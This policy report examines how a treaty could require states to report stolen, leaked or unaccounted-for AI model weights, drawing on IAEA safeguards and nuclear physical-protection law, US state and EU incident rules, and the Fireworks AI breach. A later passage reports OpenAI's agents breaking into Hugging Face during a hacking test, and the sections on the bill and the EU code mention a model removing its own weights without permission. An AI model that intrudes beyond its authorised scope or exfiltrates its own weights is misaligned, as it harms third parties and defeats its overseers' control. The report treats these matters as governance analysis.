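# Reporting Stolen or Leaked AI Model Weights: Lessons from Nuclear Material Accounting

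## Model weights, and what a duty to report their theft would cover

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that make an artificial intelligence (AI) model work. A developer stores them as a file, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. If states agreed to limit advanced AI, they might declare their most capable models to an international agency, much as they now declare nuclear material. Should they also have to tell the agency when a declared model's weights are stolen or leaked, or when a copy turns up that nobody can account for? Nuclear accounting is the obvious comparison because states already keep records of nuclear material for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and must report to it when material goes missing. For AI, the duty is only a proposal. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026),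 the only binding treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention opened for signature in 2024, creates no duties specific to general-purpose models.

### What a thief takes

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses "weights" for every parameter that a model learns from its training data. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. During training, the developer also saves the weights at intervals. Each saved version, called a checkpoint, can be run as a model in its own right,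 and a late one may be nearly as good as the finished model.

Unlike stealing uranium, which leaves the owner with less of it, copying model weights leaves the original unchanged. The owner can keep running the model without noticing the theft, and cannot detect it by checking the original. Any evidence would be in access logs, records of outgoing data, or a copy that surfaces elsewhere.

The owner also cannot recall weights that have left its control, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. The same article describes how, in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days. A company can switch off a model that customers reach through its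 own service, but not a copy on a thief's computers. The safeguards it runs around the service, such as account bans and monitoring of requests, don't apply to that copy either. Nevo and colleagues describe the thief's ability to abuse the model as nearly unrestrained.

They also list about 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, about a dozen of which are probably beyond criminals but within reach of states. They judge that nobody in 2024 could protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. A state's claim that a foreign service stole its weights is therefore plausible on its face, and an agency could not dismiss it as absurd.

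### Why a copy is cheap to adapt

The holder of a copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to adapt it to a task. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training. The result is a derived model, meaning one made by altering the weights of an earlier model.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires no reports or approvals for training runs below 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia chips designed for AI work, can perform that many in about a week. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the draft allows a cluster of that size to stay outside monitored facilities. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, three hundred times as much. The same sixteen chips would need roughly six years to do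 that.

These figures show what the draft would leave unmonitored, but not what a useful military adaptation would require, which would depend on the model and the job. Scher and colleagues defend the threshold partly by arguing that models trained at the 10^22 scale have so far looked innocuous. That reasoning fits a model trained from scratch, but it is weaker for a week of fine-tuning on a frontier model, which starts from everything the frontier model has already learned.

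Whether a compute limit covers such a run depends on which compute is counted. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records a disagreement over whether thresholds should cover only the original training or also later training and use. If the later run is added to the original total, fine-tuning a model that was already over the limit is also over it. If each run is counted separately, the fine-tuning is far below the limit.

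### The treaty assumed

Suppose a treaty requires each party to declare certain models to an international body, referred to here as "the agency". The agency keeps a register of who holds each model's weights, at which sites, and in how many copies. Weights on the register are called declared weights. The register includes late checkpoints, because otherwise a thief could take a near-finished version that no state had declared. The parties either forbid military adaptation of declared models or allow it only when the state declares the adaptation as well. A party that uses declared weights in breach of this rule commits diversion, a term from nuclear safeguards.

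Published drafts supply much of this. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also starts from an upper limit on training compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most useful detail for this report. It sets up a technical body, and parties send that body a register of their large chip clusters and update it at least every 90 days. They also report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, along with its code and data, and hand over checkpoints on request.

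The draft, though, counts chips and training runs. It has no register of copies of weights, and none of its fifteen articles requires a party to report the theft of weights. Its closest provision requires a party that discovers a training run above the limits to report and halt it. The draft also does not single out military adaptation, since its prohibitions depend on the scale of training and on whether research leads towards superintelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) does include rules about particular models, giving as hypothetical examples regular testing of frontier models for risks to international security and shared access to a specific model. An agency could hardly enforce such rules without being able to tell models apart, so a register of models is a modest extension, smaller than a duty to report theft.

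Two provisions of the Scher draft would complicate a duty to report theft. The first allows the technical body to hold checkpoints, so weights could also be stolen or leaked from there, and the register would have to include the body's copies. The second has the body pass everything it receives to the United States and China, so a state reporting a theft would be telling its most interested rivals that its security had failed.

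The agency's powers would presumably resemble those of the IAEA. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the IAEA inspects and weighs evidence but cannot punish, and has to refer violations to the UN Security Council and member states. It also runs an emergency centre that spreads information quickly in a nuclear crisis. A report of stolen weights would help with both emergency response and inspection, because it would warn other governments that an unknown party may hold a dangerous model and give the agency an account of the copy before anyone had to ask about it.

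Interest in such a body is real but unsettled. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, and more than 30 countries backed a declaration urging states to explore whether AI needs a new institution. Inc. Russia, citing a report by The Information, says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that an agency modelled on the IAEA is one of three ways control of advanced AI might develop. An incident-reporting rule could cover many things other than stolen weights.

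### Theft, leak and unexplained copy

Weights are stolen when somebody copies them without the holder's permission, whether an outsider who breaks in or an insider who abuses their position. The standard example is a foreign actor stealing the weights of a powerful AI system, which *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents as one of three emergencies the US government should prepare for. The paper warns that a theft or leak could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond to a dangerous model, and it calls for channels that can carry urgent warnings between countries.

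Treaties bind states, but most frontier weights are held by companies. If a state's own security service copies weights from a company in that country without permission, the company may report a theft in good faith. Under the treaty, however, the copying is diversion, because the state has taken declared weights for itself. The reporting duty would therefore have to define theft in advance as a taking by someone other than the state or anyone acting for it. Otherwise, the state could mislead the agency by passing on the company's honest report.

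In a leak, the weights become available to unauthorised people, and often to anyone who looks. An employee might post the file, or a research partner might leave it on an open server. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Few thefts or leaks of weights are known.

An unexplained copy is a copy of declared weights, or evidence of one, that the holder's records do not account for. For example, the register might list five copies of a model, and an inspector might find a sixth on a contractor's backup server. A careless engineer may have put it there, an intruder may have left it there while stealing the weights, or the state may have been preparing to move it to a military site. Unexplained copies are the closest AI equivalent to what nuclear accountants call material unaccounted for. Including them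 makes the duty demanding, because a state must report them before the cause is established. If the duty covered only thefts and leaks, it would bind a state only once the state knew, or admitted, what had happened.

A duty to report stolen weights would not cover distillation, which trains one model on the answers of another, although people loosely call it model theft. The distiller never obtains the weights file, so the number of copies stays the same and the register stays correct. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese firms used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September 2026 three US security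 agencies were warning of industrial-scale campaigns by six China-based firms. A government may have good reason to want reports of distillation too.

The duty would not cover openly released weights, for a different reason. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above their 10^24 FLOP limit as of mid-2025, and note that developers have published the weights of many of them. Anyone may download those weights, so an accounting system could not meaningfully record them as stolen.

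### What a claim of theft could explain

The comparison with uranium is weaker here. A state that wants to build a secret bomb from declared uranium has to remove metal from the declared stock, which leaves a shortage in its accounts that a claim of theft would explain. It can make a secret military version of a declared model without removing anything, because it already has the weights or can get them from a company on its own soil. Its engineers copy the file to a military cluster and fine-tune it there. The original stays on its server, where an inspector can compare it with the register and find it unchanged.

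So the state can adapt the model without any theft, real or invented, and it has nothing to explain as long as nobody notices the copy. A false claim of theft becomes useful only when a copy or a derived model turns up where none should be. The state might file the claim early as an alibi, but even then the alibi helps only if one turns up later.

States seem to have both the motive and the means to fake a theft. Finke expects that where no party can switch off another's chips, great powers would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. If so, a state caught with a stray copy would have a strong reason to pose as a victim. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars on evading verification, and doctored server logs and a staged break-in would cost very little by comparison. An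 honest state could also have trouble under the dispute procedure in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A party questioned about its compliance must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and give a clarification within five days, which is not long to reconstruct an intrusion that may have happened months before.

A state would make the claim in one of three situations:

1. There is a gap in the records. Logs show, say, that two terabytes left a data centre one night, and no authorised copy matches them. The state says that an intruder took the weights. Its own engineers could have sent them to a military site and left the same trace. No second model has appeared, so the whole argument is about records, most of which the state itself keeps.

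2. Investigators find a derived model in use by an unknown party. They might recover it from a seized server after a cyberattack, and tests might suggest that somebody made it from the state's declared weights. The state says that criminals or a foreign service robbed it. If so, it is a victim, though perhaps one that should have spoken up earlier. If not, the unknown party may be a unit of its own forces, or a group working for them.

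3. Inspectors find a derived model with the state's own forces, and the state says that it came from a thief. Perhaps a broker sold it to them, or they captured it from a hostile group that had stolen it. This is the hardest version to believe, since the forces had a much shorter route to the same weights at home. It would also excuse less than it seems to. A theft could account for how the model reached the forces, but they would still be holding a military adaptation that the treaty forbids or that the state had failed to declare.

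## What nuclear treaties require when material is stolen or missing

Two sets of nuclear rules cover missing material. Safeguards agreements require a state to account to the IAEA for its nuclear material, so that the agency can detect whether the state itself is diverting some. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires states to protect material from theft and to help one another after a theft. One missing container can fall under both, and the state must then send a different report to each set of recipients.

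### The state's own books

Every non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 7, the state runs its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies the findings, partly by taking its own measurements.

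The state divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas, zones where operators can measure what enters, what leaves and what is there at stocktaking. It keeps records for at least five years, and these must include what staff did to find the cause and size of any accidental or unmeasured loss.

The state sends the IAEA two kinds of routine report based on these records. It reports any inventory change within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. Within 30 days of each stocktaking, it also sends a material balance report, which compares the books with the measurements and lists any MUF on a separate line. States therefore routinely report small unexplained differences. According to IAEA (1985), a booklet on how safeguards work at different kinds of plant, accounting anomalies generally have innocent causes, such as recording or measurement errors.

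States also record theft in their routine accounts. Paragraph 107 lists "other loss" among the entries that reduce an inventory, with accidental loss and theft as examples. Suppose the books show 100 kilograms of plutonium and staff find only 92. If nobody can explain the gap, the state reports 8 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, as material unaccounted for (MUF). If the state records a theft of 8 kilograms instead, the book figure falls to 92 and the MUF disappears. A false claim of theft would therefore balance the accounts, at least until the IAEA questioned the entry.

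### The special report

A loss of that size would normally call for a special report as well. Paragraph 68 requires one "without delay" in two situations:

- An unusual incident or circumstance leads the state to believe that it has or may have lost nuclear material, in an amount above an agreed limit.
- The containment, meaning the structures and barriers that restrict access to the material, has unexpectedly changed so much that somebody could remove material without permission. Nothing need be missing.

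For shipments between countries, paragraph 97 adds that a significant delay can be enough to require a report, and it sets no minimum amount of material. Neither paragraph mentions theft. The state must report once it believes that material may be gone, whatever the cause, so it cannot wait for the police to finish investigating.

The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), a template for the detailed arrangements between each state and the agency, defines "without delay" as within 72 hours "following the reported event". The state must send its special report by cable, telex or telephone within that time and follow it with a letter. If the loss occurs during an international transfer, the state must report it immediately upon learning of the incident. A separate attachment for each facility gives the loss limits.

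The 72-hour rule is oddly worded for a theft that nobody notices at first. If a guard discovers in June that somebody emptied a container in March, the 72 hours after the theft ended months earlier. The drafters presumably meant 72 hours from the discovery, but they didn't write that. The rule for transfers avoids the problem because its time limit runs from when the state learns of the incident.

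The required contents of a special report are loosely defined. The template refers to numbered forms for routine reports but to none for special reports. The IAEA's guide to report formats, *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (IAEA, 2017), cites the paragraphs on accounting reports in its heading but not paragraph 68, which covers special reports. Apparently a state need not give a cause or name a suspect in its first message. The IAEA can ask for more under paragraph 69, and the template calls for an answer immediately or as soon as possible, compared with 30 days for a question about a routine report.

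A government often depends on the plant operator to tell it about a loss, so it has to extend its own reporting duty to the operator. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Special reports* requires operators of facilities under IAEA safeguards to telephone the commission immediately if they lose more than the amount stated in their licence. Frontier AI developers would need a similar rule.

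The duty is weaker in some countries. According to the IAEA, more than 100 states with very little nuclear material have protocols that suspend many procedures in Part II of the agreement, which includes paragraph 68. Nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards on looser terms. Britain's agreement, published by the UK Government (2018), allows it to exclude facilities for national security reasons and to remove them from the list of facilities at any time. The United States and China are also nuclear-weapon states, so if they agreed to report stolen or leaked model weights, they would be accepting a duty for AI that neither accepts in full for uranium.

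### What the IAEA can do with a report

Under paragraph 73, the IAEA may make a special inspection to verify a special report, or whenever it considers the state's information, including its explanations, inadequate. On a routine visit, inspectors may see only agreed points in a plant and the required records. A special inspection can give them access to other places and information.

But the IAEA must first consult the state, and under paragraph 77 it obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the question can go to arbitration or to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. In an urgent case, the Board can call on the state to act before the dispute is settled. A state can still refuse, as North Korea did in 1993.

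The Board's main power to respond to a refusal comes from paragraph 19, which lets it act if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It doesn't have to find that the state diverted anything. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the existing checks provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. IAEA (1983), a booklet on the aims and limits of safeguards, lists missing material that nobody can adequately explain as one example of when the IAEA cannot verify this. A state that cannot show that a real theft took place could therefore face the same proceedings as a state that lied.

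The formal penalties are modest. The Board can report the state to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, cut off assistance, ask for supplied material back, and suspend membership rights. According to the 1983 booklet, the individual reactions of other governments are likely to matter more. By 1983, the IAEA's Director General had told the Board of only two cases in which his staff could not give the required assurance. Both arose under an older type of agreement and were later resolved.

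### Must the IAEA find out who took it?

If an unexplained loss is enough for the Board to act, the IAEA may not need to identify who took the material. Buechler (1983), an IAEA official, takes this view in the training lecture *Objectives, Diversion of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA Safeguards System*. Under paragraph 28, safeguards aim to detect diversion to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so Buechler concludes that the IAEA does not have to learn what anyone does with diverted material. Buechler adds that establishing who is responsible is not an objective of safeguards either.

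The IAEA's published explanation supports only half of Buechler's claim. A footnote in the agency's 1985 booklet repeats the point about use almost word for word, but it has no sentence about responsibility. The model agreement, INFCIRC/153, provides stronger support. None of its paragraphs directs the IAEA to identify a culprit, and paragraph 19 can be applied without identifying one. Buechler's claim is therefore a fair reading of the agreement, though the agreement doesn't state it as a rule.

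Checking a claim of theft can overlap with checking for diversion by the state. Paragraph 72 lets inspectors check the possible causes of material unaccounted for (MUF), and the 1985 booklet describes follow-up work on every anomaly to find its cause. If the state says the cause was theft, inspectors have to ask whether a theft took place, which is close to asking whether the state took the material itself. Buechler's lecture shows why they would ask. It treats the state as the potential diverter, and its list of ways to conceal a removal includes evidence that the material was discarded or accidentally lost. A diverter could also leave the gap in the books as MUF and offer innocent explanations for it.

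The answer depends partly on what counts as diversion. VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, defines it as using the material for a purpose the agreement prohibits. Under that definition, missing plutonium does not count as diverted until someone has evidence of what happened to it afterwards. The IAEA does not need that evidence, because its definition includes the words "purposes unknown".

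### Withdrawing material for a permitted military use

INFCIRC/153 prohibits nuclear explosives but allows some other military uses of nuclear material, such as fueling a submarine's reactor. Under paragraph 14, the state must tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that it has not promised to keep that material for peaceful use and will not turn it into explosives while safeguards are off. The state and the IAEA then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.

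The IAEA learns the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. According to the IAEA's 1983 booklet, no non-nuclear-weapon state had yet used nuclear energy for such an activity.

Paragraph 14 gives a state a lawful alternative to inventing a theft, but it leaves a gap in reporting because the duty to report covers only material subject to safeguards. If a thief took fuel from a naval base during the exempt period, the state would apparently not have to report the theft under paragraph 68, although it would still have to correct the total it had given the IAEA.

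### When the danger is a thief

The physical protection rules treat the state as the guard of nuclear material and a possible victim of theft. Article 5 of the 1979 *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* covers theft, robbery and any other unlawful taking, as well as credible threats of these. The state must take appropriate steps to inform other states "which appear to it to be concerned" as soon as possible, and international organisations "where appropriate". Parties to the convention must help recover the material, to the maximum feasible extent, when any state asks. Recovered material goes back to its owner.

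Unlike paragraph 68, Article 5 sets no minimum quantity. But it applies only to an unlawful taking or a credible threat of one, so an accounting discrepancy alone does not trigger it. It also would not cover a removal ordered by the government itself, since that government would be unlikely to call its own order unlawful.

Article 6(2) lets a state withhold information that its national law bars it from communicating, or that would jeopardise its security or the protection of the material. Article 14(3) adds that if material is stolen within a state and both the suspect and the material stay there, the Convention does not require the state to share any information about the criminal proceedings. No inspectors check an Article 5 notice. States can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins.

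The Convention applies only to material used for peaceful purposes. From the start, Article 5 required parties to give notice of domestic thefts as well as thefts from international shipments, but the detailed protection levels applied only to international transport. The *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, in force since 2016, also requires each party to run a physical protection system for material and facilities used for peaceful purposes on its territory, including rapid measures to locate and recover "missing or stolen" material.

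The amendment also changed several details:

- Article 5 now names the IAEA among the bodies to inform, although still only where appropriate.
- States must cooperate over sabotage, or a credible threat of it, as well as theft.
- A state that receives information in confidence may pass it to third parties only with the sender's consent.
- The text now expressly excludes material that a state uses or keeps for military purposes, and much of what armed forces do in their official duties.

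The amendment did not add a fixed deadline. It kept Article 6(2) and extended it to information that would jeopardise the protection of facilities. It also left responsibility for physical protection entirely to each state. Morawiecki, an IAEA official who coordinated its work on physical protection, also described this as each state's responsibility, but accepted that other states have a legitimate interest in how well a neighbour guards its material.

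The IAEA has run the Incident and Trafficking Database since 1995. Participating governments voluntarily report thefts, losses and other unauthorised events involving nuclear and other radioactive material. The database helps governments share warnings and see patterns, but no treaty requires them to report incidents to it.

### What the clauses would mean for weights

| Clause | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Exemption | Consequence |
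|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 63: routine reports | Inventory change, or stocktaking | 30 days after the month ends, or 30 days after stocktaking | IAEA | Some exemptions for small quantities | Routine inspection and questions about MUF |
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 68: special report | Possible loss above the facility's limit, or a change in containment that makes removal possible | 72 hours | IAEA | Losses below the limit; apparently also material withdrawn under paragraph 14 | Clarification, special inspection, possible Board action |
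| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 97: transfers | Possible loss, including a significant delay, between countries | Immediately | IAEA | None stated | Same as paragraph 68 |
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 14: military withdrawal | Planned non-explosive military use | Before the withdrawal | IAEA | Classified details of the activity | Safeguards stop until the material returns to peaceful use |
| Convention, Article 5, as amended | Theft, other unlawful taking, or credible threat | As soon as possible | States that appear concerned; IAEA where appropriate | Article 6(2); military material | Help with recovery, but no inspection |
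| Incident and Trafficking Database | Theft, loss or other unauthorised event | None binding | IAEA and participating states | Participation is voluntary | None in law |

No treaty applies these clauses to AI, so they can only be extended to weights by analogy. The routine reports would become regular updates from a copy ledger, which records the location and holder of every authorised copy of a model. Theft reduces an inventory of plutonium, but theft of weights would add a copy whose holder is unknown. Since nobody can recall that copy, its ledger entry might stay open indefinitely.

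Paragraph 68's loss limit would be of little use for model weights. A plant may mislay a few grams of plutonium without endangering anyone, but one complete copy of the weights is the whole model. The containment trigger looks much more useful, because the first sign of a theft may be a broken barrier. A state might have to report, for example, that an intruder had controlled an administrator's account or that someone had turned off the limit on outgoing data. The treaty would have to list the barriers for each site, as the nuclear arrangements do. Otherwise every newly discovered software flaw could require a report, and the agency would receive more than it could handle. The 72 hours would also have to run from discovery.

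Model weights have no close equivalent to a late shipment of nuclear material between countries. A sensible substitute would be a receiving site that fails to confirm it got the file, or a temporary copy made in transit that nobody can show was deleted.

Special inspections would carry over less well to model weights. Inspectors checking a claimed theft would first want the developer's logs, and then perhaps access to the military cluster where a secret adaptation could be running. A government would resist the second request most, and under the nuclear model inspectors would need its agreement. Paragraph 19 is the fallback for nuclear material, but it assumes that the IAEA can normally verify that nothing is missing. An intact original of a model's weights doesn't show whether extra copies exist, so an agency might never be able to rule out diversion. If that alone allowed penalties, every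 party could be penalized at any time. The AI version would need a more specific trigger, such as an unexplained copy or a refusal to hand over logs.

The phrase "purposes unknown" would be worth adopting because it would let the agency treat an unexplained copy as a breach of the accounts without first proving that a military unit had used it. The agency could also demand answers from the state before it knew who made the copy.

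A version of paragraph 14 for AI models would let a state declare a permitted military adaptation without revealing what the adapted model does. But paragraph 14 relies on the nuclear material being returned, and a military unit can return one copy of a model while keeping another, so the agency would have to keep the adapted model on its register permanently. The reporting duty should also cover copies held at military sites, because neither set of nuclear rules clearly requires a state to report a theft from such a site.

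Article 5 would cover warnings to other governments. With uranium, the states concerned may be the neighbours and those along a smuggling route. Stolen weights can reach any country within hours, so a state could reasonably conclude that every party is concerned, or that it cannot tell which ones are, which would be less helpful. Recovering the weights would mean finding and wiping copies while preserving evidence.

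Article 6(2) is the most dangerous clause to copy, because a state could invent a theft, announce it and then withhold the logs on security grounds. If it blamed an employee at home, an equivalent of Article 14(3) would let it withhold the criminal file too. A treaty could allow such secrecy in warnings between governments if a separate duty, modelled on paragraphs 68 and 69 of INFCIRC/153, still required the state to give the agency a full account. The agency would then have to protect what it received. INFCIRC/153 bars the IAEA from passing such information to other states, except for what its Board needs, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues would send everything to the United States and China.

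A voluntary database of stolen and leaked weights could start without a treaty and would give governments some practice describing such incidents. But a state hiding an adaptation could omit its own case or file a false report without facing an inspector.

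## How stolen and leaked weights are reported today

Companies that lose control of model weights have mostly decided for themselves whom to tell. California has required frontier AI developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, but both states count a theft of weights as one only if somebody dies or is injured. The European Union's code of practice has no such condition, but companies sign it voluntarily. Two bills in the US House of Representatives would require more, but neither would have the United States tell other governments about a theft.

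### What outsiders know

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights illegally. Outsiders know of only a few thefts, according to Alper's Reuters report on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. None of the five immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

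Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent letters to nine AI companies in April. They asked whether each company has a policy of notifying the US government when it detects a security threat (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). They also asked Amazon how many Chinese nationals have privileged access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The senators probably would not have asked about notification if the government already received such reports routinely.

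The small number of known thefts is weak evidence of how many have happened, because the states best able to steal weights are probably also the best at hiding the theft. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that two people familiar with the matter place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at that level can repel ordinary attacks but remains exposed to espionage by capable states. Anthropic accepts that it has to invest more in defending against such attackers, while OpenAI says it has several layers of protection.

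The two best-known cases are leaks, which became known because somebody published the files. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. In January 2024 a user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A few days later, the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models.

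In both cases the developer had given the file to outsiders, and one of them apparently passed it on. A foreign intelligence service would more likely keep its copy secret, so a count based on files that surface in public would miss the thefts an agency most needs to know about.

### Weights at a hosting company

In October 2026, intruders accessed model weights at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. The weights were unfinished and belonged to a few of those customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Most of the dates below come from the same report. The dates for Notion, a customer that makes workplace software, come from *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (UA.News, 2026).

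- 6 October: attackers used stolen internal credentials to reach secrets, such as access keys, that a few customers had stored for evaluation jobs.
- 9 October: Fireworks published its first notice. It had found no sign of a leak of account or model data.
- 23 and 24 October: attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. From there they entered its development systems and ran an unauthorised job. Fireworks detected them on the 24th.
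- 2 November: Fireworks told Notion about the breach. The early assessment was that it had exposed only synthetic test data.
- 6 November: Fireworks warned Notion that the attackers might have reached real customer records. Two days later the companies had a confirmed list.
- 9 November: Fireworks published an updated notice, and the data it listed included unfinished model weights.

Fireworks said publicly that weights were involved 16 days after it detected the second intrusion. If the attackers had already reached the weights in the first intrusion, as UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) suggests, the delay was 34 days.

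Press accounts of the loss also differ. Inc. Russia lists model weights among the compromised data, while *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions only "datasets and other AI-related data". 杨 describes the weights as both illegally accessed and leaked. The difference between access and leakage matters for a treaty because an intruder can open a file without extracting a copy.

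It is also unclear who did it. Greig reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. According to 杨, the group wanted access tokens to resell the use of AI models at the victims' expense. UNN reports that nobody had yet identified who was behind the second intrusion. If the criminal explanation is right, the attackers came across the weights while looking for something else. That makes it easier to believe a state that says criminals took its model, but only slightly, since unfinished models on development machines are presumably much easier to reach than a well-guarded frontier model.

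Fireworks informed law enforcement and the affected customers, though the customers did not all find out at once. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, warned its users on 30 October, according to Inc. Russia. Fireworks told Notion three days later.

If a developer had kept declared weights at Fireworks and received the same notices as Notion, it would have heard of the breach nine days after Fireworks detected it and learned that real data might be involved thirteen days after detection. A deadline that starts when the developer knows would not have started before then. A treaty would therefore have to cover hosting companies too, or at least give them a deadline for warning the developers whose weights they hold.

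The break-in itself would also have to trigger a report. Fireworks knew on 24 October that somebody had entered its development systems, but apparently did not know that weights were affected. Paragraph 68 of the nuclear model agreement requires a report when a barrier fails, even if nothing is known to be missing.

### How long attribution takes

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. They did not steal weights, but each step from attack to attribution has a reported date. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and suspected an autonomous AI agent, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

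OpenAI (2026) updated its notice on 29 July to say it was still working with the security firm CrowdStrike to confirm what the models had done in both companies' networks and whether they had affected anyone else. Outside researchers published their findings about the agents' behaviour on 26 August, six weeks after the attack.

OpenAI ran the agents, held the logs and cooperated with the victim, but it still took about a week to recognise its agents' work. A foreign service that had copied a model would not cooperate. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a party five days to clarify a suspicious event. If those five days had started with Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's first acknowledgement would have arrived just in time and its full account more than a month late. So a state that cannot name the thief within a week isn't necessarily hiding anything.

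Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company ran its forensic analysis with an openly released model on its own servers, so that the attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed inside the company. Inspectors could examine a developer's logs the same way, on the developer's premises, without spreading the evidence.

### State laws and the European code

California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so neither deadline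 applies to a theft that has hurt nobody.

The injury condition makes the law nearly useless as a warning of theft. A thief may hold the weights for months before using them, and someone would then have to trace the injury back to the stolen copy. The condition does keep the number of reports low, and a developer can still report any theft to the police.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, was broader than California's law. It gave developers 72 hours to report the theft or accidental release of weights, or unauthorised access to them, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. In 2026, before this rule had applied to anyone, the state amended the law to adopt the same condition as California but kept the 72-hour deadline.

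The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice gives signatories specific deadlines. They have to send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the removal of weights by an intruder or by the model itself. They send it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and where appropriate to national authorities. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A series of reports would have been useful in the Fireworks breach, because the company's first assessment had found no leak of model data.

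### The bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers it covers. A covered developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. For weights, the bill lists four kinds of event:

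- unauthorised access to weights, or their theft
- an attempted theft that the developer thinks had a credible prospect of success
- evidence that weights have left the developer's control or that somebody has materially compromised them
- a model's own attempt to remove weights without permission, outside a test.

A separate clause covers near misses, such as a theft that failed only because the intruder was incompetent. It applies if the theft was reasonably likely to succeed and would have seriously endangered national security or public safety.

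The first report may be incomplete. The developer must describe the event, give the date of discovery and identify any suspected attacker or route of entry, as far as it knows. It must then send supplements. The Secretary must require faster reports when serious harm is imminent or continuing, and must inform congressional leaders of such cases within 48 hours.

The bill's protection for reporting developers is unusually strong. Nobody may use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no US government body may use its contents to regulate or penalise that developer. Officials may still use the report to deal with a danger or to enforce the reporting duty, and the developer remains liable for anything others can prove from independent sources.

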